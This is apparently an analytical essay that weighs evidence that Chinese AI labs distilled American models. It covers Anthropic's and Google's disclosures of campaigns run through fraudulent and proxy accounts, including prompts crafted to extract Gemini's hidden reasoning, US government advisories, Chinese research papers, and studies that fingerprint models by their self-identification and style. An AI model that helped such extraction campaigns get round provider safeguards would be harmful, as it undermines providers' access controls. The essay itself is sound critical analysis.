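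Bulk collection is also plausible, although automated requests alone do not show that DeepSeek planned to train on the outputs. DeepSeek had at least one ordinary reason to send such requests, since its paper reports R1's score on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality judged by an OpenAI model. Such testing would not easily explain why employees hid where their requests came from.

Showing that DeepSeek trained on the collected outputs is much harder. Nolan notes that OpenAI could struggle to prove what DeepSeek did without DeepSeek's internal data. DeepSeek admits that text from OpenAI's models reached V3-Base through the web, but that didn't require an OpenAI account. Mahmood also mentions that V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT, which web text could explain too.

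On whether the outputs improved R1, Mahmood concedes that distillation's effect on Chinese progress is "hard to estimate". He argues that independent innovation probably wouldn't keep Chinese models a consistent few months behind American ones, whereas distillation naturally would. Epoch AI has suggested that a steady difference in computing power could have the same effect.

If DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is true, undisclosed OpenAI outputs added after pre-training could have made R1 considerably better at coding but only slightly better at competition mathematics. The intermediate version of R1 trained on the 800,000 examples, including those reused from V3, scored 44.8% on Aider-Polyglot, a coding test, up from 25.6% for the version before it. On the AIME problems, the score rose only from 74.0% to 78.1%. Other new data, including examples of software engineering, also contributed to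 these gains, so the scores give only a rough idea of where OpenAI data could have helped.

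## Disclosures by Anthropic, Google and US agencies in 2026

Press and congressional accounts of OpenAI's February 2026 letter describe how DeepSeek employees accessed OpenAI's models, but not how much output they took. Google and Anthropic published counts the same month. The US government issued a memo in April and a joint advisory in September.

### Google and Anthropic in February

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out on 12 February, the same day as OpenAI's letter. It describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before showing it to users. Google concluded from the range of questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. Google did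 not name a company or country behind the campaign and attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, so the report adds little to the case against Chinese labs in particular.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the labs got around this by using proxy services, which resell access to American models through large pools of accounts. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

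| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against a list of criteria, safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, agents that operate a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and the coordination of tools |

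"Agentic" here describes work that a model carries out over many steps, using software tools as it goes.

Anthropic says it identified each lab with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its public product plans, and Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

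A single request rarely looks suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any customer might send that once, but the people running hundreds of coordinated accounts are probably building a dataset if those accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

### From exchanges to tokens

The exchange counts alone say little about how much text the labs obtained. In Interconnects, Lambert made a rough conversion for Moonshot and MiniMax, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange:

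$$(3.4 + 13)\ \text{million} \times 10{,}000 = 164\ \text{billion}$$

$$(3.4 + 13)\ \text{million} \times 25{,}000 = 410\ \text{billion}$$

Lambert rounds this to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. His team's Olmo 3 had an SFT dataset of about 20 billion tokens, so the two labs may have collected roughly 8 to 20 times as much. He thinks that making a dataset like Olmo 3's ten times larger would be very reasonable, and that this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

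The weak point in Lambert's estimate is the assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Coding agents usually resend the whole conversation with every request, including any files the model has read. If the assumed figure includes that repeated material, the total greatly overstates how much distinct text the labs obtained. The labs would also have discarded some of that text, since developers filter what they collect before training on it.

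On the same assumption, DeepSeek obtained 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the three-company total and at most about a fifth of Olmo 3's SFT dataset. Lambert expected the data to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and suspected that a small team had collected it without most of the company knowing. Some of the requests were only for grades or politically safe wording, which would have done little for the model's general ability.

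DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look larger when compared with the 800,000 examples in R1's main round of supervised fine-tuning. A lab that chose its requests very carefully could have added noticeably to a dataset of that size, but the exchanges could hardly account for much of DeepSeek's general progress.

### Alibaba, and much larger counts

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a report on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext. That averages about 640,000 a day.

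Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gives much higher numbers. It adds two companies not named in the government's advisory, the phone maker Xiaomi, which develops the MiMo models, and SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. All the counts below are minimums.

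| Company | February disclosure | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 28.8 million in 45 days | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | None | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | None | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | None | No count |
| Z.AI | None | None | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | None | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

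The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the American think tank SCSP, gives a total of 44.8 million exchanges but uses only the February and June disclosures. Anthropic's September figure for Alibaba alone is more than three times that total.

The increase for Alibaba is hard to interpret. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges reported in the June letter took place in May or later, at least 122 million more would have followed between 6 June and the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with a peak that Anthropic puts at nearly 3 million. Either Alibaba stayed close to its peak rate for eight weeks after the letter, or Anthropic later traced earlier traffic to Alibaba that it had missed in June. In the second case, the counts would partly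 reflect how well Anthropic can identify users.

In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported for it in February, so Lambert's view that DeepSeek's use was negligible holds only for the February figure.

Some of the new requests were not written for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges to train on. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its RL environments and internal software. Z.AI used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up text it had already taken from Claude.

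For these reasons, Lambert's assumption does not fit the later counts well. It would put Alibaba's total at 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times the size of Olmo 3's SFT dataset. Alibaba is unlikely to have fine-tuned a model on close to that much text.

### The White House memo and the joint advisory

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about distillation. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" through tens of thousands of proxy accounts (quoted in Uren (2026), *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). He promised that the government would share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold the foreign groups accountable. Uren found these measures underwhelming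 and wanted tighter controls on chip exports. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a stronger measure, a bill that would authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported that Kratsios also said distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He said developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models as American defences improve. If he is right, the measured lag understates how far behind these developers are, and the lag would grow with better defences.

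In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They accused Alibaba of using Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' software engineering and customer service dialogue, and StepFun of using nine American models to improve the coding and agentic abilities of Step 4. They also said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this claim is hedged and does not say Beijing directed anyone.

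The advisory's strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but neither is good evidence for it. "Billions of tokens" could mean less text than Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax alone, and despite his estimate he would not call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training. The labs' elaborate efforts to avoid detection show that they wanted the outputs, and perhaps that they expected a provider to cut them off, but not how much worse their models would have been without those outputs.

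The agencies also say that distillation gives these companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines". If so, the lag would be longer without distillation, but the agencies don't estimate by how many months.

### The problem with the advisory's dates

According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed.

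| Models on the DeepSeek list | Released | Could have helped train the original V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | February to May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI products. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, though only GPT-4o mini came out early enough.

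The agencies may have been using "V3" and "R1" for whole families of models. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May 2025, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the May update of R1, and GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 to V3.2. This reading resolves only part of the discrepancy, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the stated period ends in mid-2025, and the advisory specifically mentions the R1 "released in early 2025".

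DeepSeek could still have used OpenAI's outputs for the original models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available throughout those models' development, which fits the report that Microsoft saw bulk extraction from OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. But neither was a reasoning model like R1, and the advisory does not list o1, the model that OpenAI's rivals were trying to match at the time. The advisory therefore does not support the theory that R1 copied o1's reasoning.

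The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The advisory lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models that MiniMax distilled to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Gemini 3 Pro could have helped only with a later version.

Moonshot's list has 18 entries, which CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported as 18 different models. At least one is a duplicate, because Nano Banana is the nickname of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, another entry. The list also includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and was far weaker than Moonshot's own models by 2025, and the open-weight GPT-oss-20b. The Apache 2.0 licence for GPT-oss-20b lets anyone train on its outputs, so Moonshot's use of it does not belong in a list of malicious distillation.

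The lists may combine every American model that each company used at some point, which somebody then matched to the company's best-known models. If so, they are reasonable evidence that the use of American models was widespread, but poor evidence of which American model was used to train which Chinese one. The claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 therefore also warrants some caution, especially since Anthropic's September report describes the Chinese campaigns as aimed at its Opus-class models.

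### What a provider can see

A provider can see the accounts, payments and internet addresses behind its traffic, and usually the prompts and responses too. These records are good evidence that somebody collected outputs in bulk, but linking that person to a lab is harder when the requests come through a proxy. Lawfare reports that professors, students, software developers, resellers and hobbyists in China use the same kinds of services as the labs. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that assigns all of a pool's traffic to one lab will overstate that lab's use.

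The counts can also be too low. When a lab buys transcripts from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, the provider sees only the original users' requests. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' exchanges with American models. Traffic from such a service would look like ordinary use by many unrelated people.

A provider normally can't see whether a lab trains on the outputs, uses them to test its own model or discards them. Anthropic nevertheless states that Alibaba's transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It doesn't explain how it knows this, but several of the labs used Claude for their own engineering, and a provider that can read those sessions may learn a good deal about what went into a model. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs.

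It would still not know how much the outputs improved the model. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. Anthropic published no scores with this claim, and the result might not hold for a lab that already has strong data and RL.

### Interests and replies

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants stricter export controls on chips. In its February post, it argues that people are wrong to take Chinese progress as evidence that the controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Whether this is true is the main question about the counterfactual lag, but the post only counts exchanges and doesn't measure their effect on Chinese progress. According to RANE (2026), a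 risk analysis firm, the June letter asked Congress to limit China's access to advanced computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that American labs can share information about distillation.

Anthropic also has a reason not to exaggerate. In Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) linked the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's plans to go public and to doubts about whether a leading lab can defend its position. Telling senators that a rival can copy Claude cheaply may help the case for export controls, but it could worry investors.

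The government's advisory is not fully independent of the companies' claims. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with the authorities, so some of the advisory may be based on the same records as Anthropic's disclosures. SCSP, which favours a strong American response, describes the exchange counts as "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts".

The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter, and The Next Web reported that none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because a company that had broken an American provider's terms would have legal reasons to say nothing, and one that had not might have them too.

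Beijing has rejected the accusations. China's embassy in Washington called the White House memo's claims "pure slander", according to Uren. After the advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Neither reply addressed the accounts, dates or volumes.

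Chinese commentators have mostly questioned American motives. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. Tian called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. He is right that the whole industry uses it, and Anthropic and the US agencies agree. They object to false accounts and use without permission, and Tian does not answer that objection.

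## What Chinese papers, documents and engineers say

The accused companies have barely responded to the American disclosures, but other Chinese documents openly discuss training on American outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

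According to the records, researchers have used American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Chinese companies have built software that automates the process, and specialist workers prepare the results for training smaller Chinese models. In government documents, Chinese officials encourage distillation because it makes AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but they do not tell companies to distill American models. The documents therefore add little support to the US agencies' claim that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", since officials can promote a technique without knowing whose models a company uses or how it got access.

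The review is good evidence that the practice is common, but much weaker evidence about the lag, because many of the documents concern small models. A small model that runs cheaply in a factory may be worth a lot of money, but it doesn't affect when a Chinese lab first matches an American frontier score.

The word "distillation" also doesn't always mean that the teacher model was American. In Interconnects, Lambert calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method in an AI researcher's daily work, and labs can make it with their own models. It therefore matters whether a document names the teacher.

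Job advertisements could reveal distillation because they describe the work a lab wants done. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examines openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.AI, Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It covers chips, data centres, products and hiring, but never mentions distillation. This is only weak evidence against heavy reliance on distillation, because Wu, Denain and Ho were not looking for it and an advertisement for data work need not name the model that supplies the data.

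### Alibaba's small Qwen models

One paper in the Reuters review, *DistilQwen2.5* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), names its teacher models and reports scores before and after distillation. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, started with four of the company's small Qwen2.5 models and gathered questions and answers from in-house and public datasets. One public dataset was a cleaned version of the GPT-3.5 outputs that Stanford had collected for Alpaca, so the material included US model outputs before the researchers queried any model themselves.

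They then had larger models improve this material, using Alibaba's own Qwen-max for Chinese text and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o for other languages. The larger models did four jobs:

- They invented new questions of the same kind and answered them. A request for an overview of Newton's first law might lead to a question about Kepler's third.
- They reworded existing questions, and rewrote answers to logic, mathematics and coding problems as step-by-step reasoning.
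- They selected the examples most likely to help a small model.
- They checked new examples for factual errors.

After fine-tuning the students on the results, the researchers trained them to match the token probabilities of larger Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They kept only the ten most probable tokens at each position, which accounted for almost all the probability.

The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's own, adjusted for answer length.

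| Student's parameters | Original model | After training on the improved text | After also matching larger Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.46 | 4.72 | 4.89 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.69 | 13.30 | 13.69 |
| 3 billion | 17.98 | 20.81 | 20.91 |
| 7 billion | 31.43 | 34.78 | 34.86 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the text. It roughly doubled the scores of the two smallest models but raised the largest model's score by only about a tenth. The gains varied by subject. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of ten, the smallest model's final score for writing rose from 6.08 to 6.68, while its coding score rose from 4.00 to 4.08 and its mathematics score stayed at 4.65.

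These scores don't separate the contribution of OpenAI's models from that of Qwen-max or the in-house data. Wang and colleagues also note that any sufficiently capable model could do the teacher's jobs. If Qwen-max could have handled English nearly as well, losing access to GPT-4 would have delayed Alibaba's project very little.

The project was also far from the frontier. Its largest student had about a tenth of the parameters of the biggest Qwen2.5 model, and all training ran on one eight-chip server. Other researchers have applied similar methods to larger students, and a Shanghai Jiao Tong University team had already trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on answers from o1.

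### GPT-4o as a starting point for reinforcement learning

*AgentConductor* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan, describes a system in which several AI agents work together on competition programming problems. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters coordinates them. It estimates how hard a problem is, selects which agents to use and sets which of them receive one another's output.

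To get the first examples of such plans, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write one for each of 450 competition problems of varying difficulty. They checked the plans for bad formatting, duplication and unsuitable complexity, then added revised plans for cases where the first attempt had failed. Together with some easier problems, this gave them 4,500 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

The manager then learned from its own plans through reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 1.5 points when the resulting program passed its tests and a penalty of 2 when it failed to produce a plan. The finished system solved more problems than rival multi-agent systems, beating the strongest by up to 14.6%.

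This fits the Zyphra developer's view that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point and that the large gains come from RL. But a comparison with rival systems can't show how well RL would have worked from a different starting point. GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the paper appeared, and several Chinese models had already overtaken it. A team that needed a few thousand plans in a fixed format could probably have obtained them from one of those models, so GPT-4o doesn't appear to have been necessary here.

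### Military and security research

In July 2026, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026). It reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, focusing on authors linked to the military and security services. Reuters had earlier examined more than 80 papers and patents on military uses of American models, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*.

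In one of his clear examples, researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, collected eight responses from OpenAI's InstructGPT to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They reported that this greatly improved their model. In another, members of a military unit used GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarise computer code, and found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the small models' summaries and GPT-3.5's.

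Other examples have less to do with copying American models. Cheung cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as evidence that researchers want to hide distillation. Judging by its title, the paper is about backdoor attacks in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and one of them secretly plants a harmful behaviour in it. Hiding a backdoor is a different problem from hiding that a model learned from Claude. Cheung also acknowledges that most of the public security papers appear to distill Chinese models. Three of his notes seem to have been mixed up. For instance, the note for a paper on removing watermarks cites a paper on classifying text with limited hardware.

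The survey's findings are also dated. Cheung estimates that these papers appear one to two years after the work, so they describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. He reasonably treats the findings as a minimum, since anyone doing more advanced distillation has good reason to conceal it. But the survey can't show how Moonshot or Alibaba trained a model in 2026. Cheung calls distillation "essential to the rise" of Chinese AI models in his summary, but describes its role as "not decisive" in his conclusion. The papers he cites fit the conclusion better, because summarising code and classifying text are narrow tasks.

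One of the legal papers does suggest that American outputs are valuable. Han Shuo, a scholar at Xiangtan University, considers the American companies' bans on distillation practically unenforceable. Han nevertheless wants China to create a compulsory licence that would let Chinese developers distill foreign models for a set fee, even if the companies objected.

### What engineers and officials say

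CNAS cites two Chinese insiders as evidence of reliance on American models. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, wrote in April 2026 that China's AI developers had to end "their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS says only that Wang "implied" dependence. In an interview the same month, Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, seemed to confirm that distillation was widespread. In CNAS's account, neither man says how much worse Chinese models would be without American outputs.

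According to AsiaOne, the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who used o1's answers similarly warned in their paper that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by the makers of stronger models. By contrast, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* defended distillation in May 2026 as a "widely accepted industry technique". Chinese officials took much the same position in July, when US Commerce Department officials raised the issue at meetings in Chengdu. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

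The most direct disagreement about the lag is between anonymous sources in the Reuters report. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this. They credited several factors, including better data, algorithms, model design and engineering, and counted distillation as just one of them.

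Distillation could be the largest of those factors and still account for less than half of the progress, so the two positions are closer than they sound. Both also assume that the lag is shrinking, which depends on how it is measured. AISI found that it had narrowed in cybersecurity, but in April Epoch AI described the general lag as fairly steady. If so, the question is whether distillation has kept it from growing.

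Some evidence supports including data on the list. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The research firm SemiAnalysis also believes that one such company, Surge AI, sold RL environments to Moonshot and Z.AI, and that these played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If so, part of the apparent effect of distillation may come from American data that Chinese labs bought openly, and cutting off model outputs would not remove that part.

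### What the labs' spending shows

CNAS also treats the labs' behaviour as evidence that distillation works. It describes the distillation campaigns as significant investments by capable companies in a cutthroat market, and says it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't worthwhile. This is a fair argument that distillation brings some benefit. A lab can test a batch of data on a small model before collecting more, so one that keeps collecting for months has probably seen an improvement.

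The argument is much weaker evidence of how large the benefit is, because American outputs are cheap. Based on Anthropic's February report and Lambert's assumptions, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 164 to 410 billion tokens. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the end of 2025. Even if the labs had paid that rate for every token, the total would have been about $4 million to $10 million. The same calculation for the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba gives $38 million to $94 million. That estimate is probably far too high, since much of the text in long coding sessions is earlier conversation that the customer sends back at a lower price.

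A company that pays $10 million for data expects it to be worth at least that much. The data may be worth far more, but we can't tell from the payment. The labs also had to pay engineers to run the accounts and risked American sanctions, so they probably expected the data to be worth more than they spent on tokens.

CNAS overstates the volume. It says that even a third of the tokens in Anthropic's February disclosure would exceed R1's entire SFT dataset "by orders of magnitude", citing an Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for that dataset. A third of Lambert's rounded total is about 8 to 21 times that estimate, or roughly one order of magnitude. The labs also collected unequal amounts, and on Lambert's assumptions DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's dataset.

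The labs may also distill mainly to save money. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was paying for one expensive query, in which an American model answers a hard question, and then using the answer repeatedly in training. That fits the Zyphra developer's suspicion, in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, that Chinese labs distill because human-made data costs far more. If so, losing access might raise a well-funded lab's costs more than it would slow the lab down.

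CNAS replies that China's own industry for such data is underdeveloped, which suggests that labs depend on distillation instead. But the reported $500 million a year suggests they can also buy from American companies. *why do some chinese ai labs distill*, a post on Interconnected, a blog unrelated to Lambert's, predicts that Chinese suppliers will meet the demand if it arises and that losing distillation permanently would be "a temporary setback for some labs".

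## Traces in the models: self-identification and style

Outsiders rarely see a lab's documents or a provider's account records, but anyone can question a finished model and check its answers for signs that it was trained on another model's outputs. Sometimes its answers name another company as its developer. More often, their wording and formatting resemble another model's, and a program can measure that resemblance over thousands of answers.

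### Models that give another company's name

A language model has no record of who built it. When a user asks, it gives the answer its training made most probable. Developers normally teach it the right answer in post-training. If they do this carelessly, the model's answer depends on older training text, much of which mentions ChatGPT.

Models often misidentify themselves, including American ones. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a post on LessWrong, reports that 36 of 102 models surveyed gave a different model's name in response to at least one prompt. DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. When asked in Chinese, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. Claude Opus 4.8 has also called itself Qwen in Chinese, according to *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill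 Alibaba's Qwen?*, which concludes that outsiders can't tell from this whether Anthropic trained on Qwen's outputs. Kimi K2.5's answer therefore doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled Claude, since the same reasoning would imply that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek and Qwen.

The answers also vary with the language of the question. In ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a vendor's page of test results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave its correct name 47% of the time in simplified Chinese and never in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 100% of the time in German and 67% in simplified Chinese. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and that a hidden instruction could make every model in one test claim a false identity. Tian was studying resellers that secretly swap one model for another, and judged a model's statements about its identity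 "useless in either direction" for catching them.

In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found identity confusion in seven of 27 models. They also collected earlier cases, including Google's Gemini-Pro claiming in Chinese to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese search company Baidu. They attributed the confusion to hallucination, because the confused models' answers otherwise differed considerably from those of the models they named. This is a good argument that nobody was secretly reselling another company's model, but a poor one against distillation, since a student model can learn from a teacher model and still answer most questions differently.

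Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude in 2026, so an API response that claims to come from Claude may really have come from Claude. Testers can avoid this problem by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves.

### An attempt to score distillation

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to score both kinds of trace. In their identity test, an automated tool repeatedly reworded questions about a model's maker, location and technology to draw out false answers, and GPT-4o mini judged the results. A strict score counted only answers in which the model claimed to be another known model or to come from that model's maker.

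Z.AI's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. DeepSeek-V3's strict score was 0.25, or about one attempt in four, but it fell to 0.07 under a harder rule that excluded questions containing identity-related keywords. The questions may therefore have prompted many of the false answers.

For the similarity test, the researchers gave 12 models the same general, mathematical and conversational prompts. A judge model rated from 1 to 5 how closely each answer resembled the answer from GPT-4o's August 2024 version in style, logic and detail.

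| Model | Developer | Average similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | OpenAI | 4.240 |
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | 4.174 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 4.102 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Z.AI | 4.045 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 4.045 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 3.880 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.740 |
| Doubao-Pro | ByteDance | 3.720 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 3.628 |

The ranking looks plausible, but the study didn't include a model that had certainly never trained on OpenAI's text, so we can't tell what score an independent developer's model would get. The study also didn't compare otherwise identical models trained on different amounts of GPT-4o's output. The researchers did fine-tune a small Qwen model on the test data itself, and its similarity score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. This shows that copying raises the score, but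 other things may raise it too, since two good solutions to a maths problem will share much of their logic whoever wrote them.

Some of the study's own results suggest that the scores measure something other than distillation:

- The pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B had a strict identity score of 0.288, higher than Qwen-Max or DeepSeek-V3. After Meta's post-training it scored 0.082. The largest Qwen2.5 model fell from 0.211 to zero. The identity test therefore depends heavily on how well a developer teaches a model its name.
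- Microsoft's Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as explicitly designed for GPT distillation, mostly said that Microsoft had developed it, alone or with OpenAI.
- DeepSeek has published small models that it distilled from R1. On maths problems they scored only 3.2 to 3.8 for similarity to R1, while a Gemini reasoning model scored 4.4 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview. R1's known students thus resembled their teacher less than a Google model resembled OpenAI's.

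About 32% of Qwen-Max's strict failures involved Claude, and the model often declined to play a role and then introduced itself as Claude. Lee and colleagues infer that it had absorbed a good deal of Claude's safety training. Web text explains this less easily than it explains a model calling itself ChatGPT, because Qwen-Max reproduced a particular way of refusing as well as a name. Even so, the finding can't show whether Alibaba collected Claude's outputs itself or found them in somebody else's dataset.

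### How a classifier recognises a chatbot

A model's style is harder for a developer to correct than the name it gives for itself. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

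Word choice carries much of the signal. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", and Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". A classifier was still 88.9% accurate after the researchers shuffled the words in each answer, and 91.8% accurate after another model translated the answers into Chinese. Using only formatting, such as headings and bullet points, it was 73.1% accurate.

DeepSeek-V3 did not write exactly like GPT-4o. A classifier told their answers apart with 97.2% accuracy, although that was the lowest figure for any pair among the five models. To find out which models are most alike, Sun and colleagues added Phi-4 to the group, trained a classifier on five of the six models and made it attribute the sixth model's answers to one of those five. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It also tended to attribute Claude's and Gemini's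 answers to ChatGPT, but it attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4.

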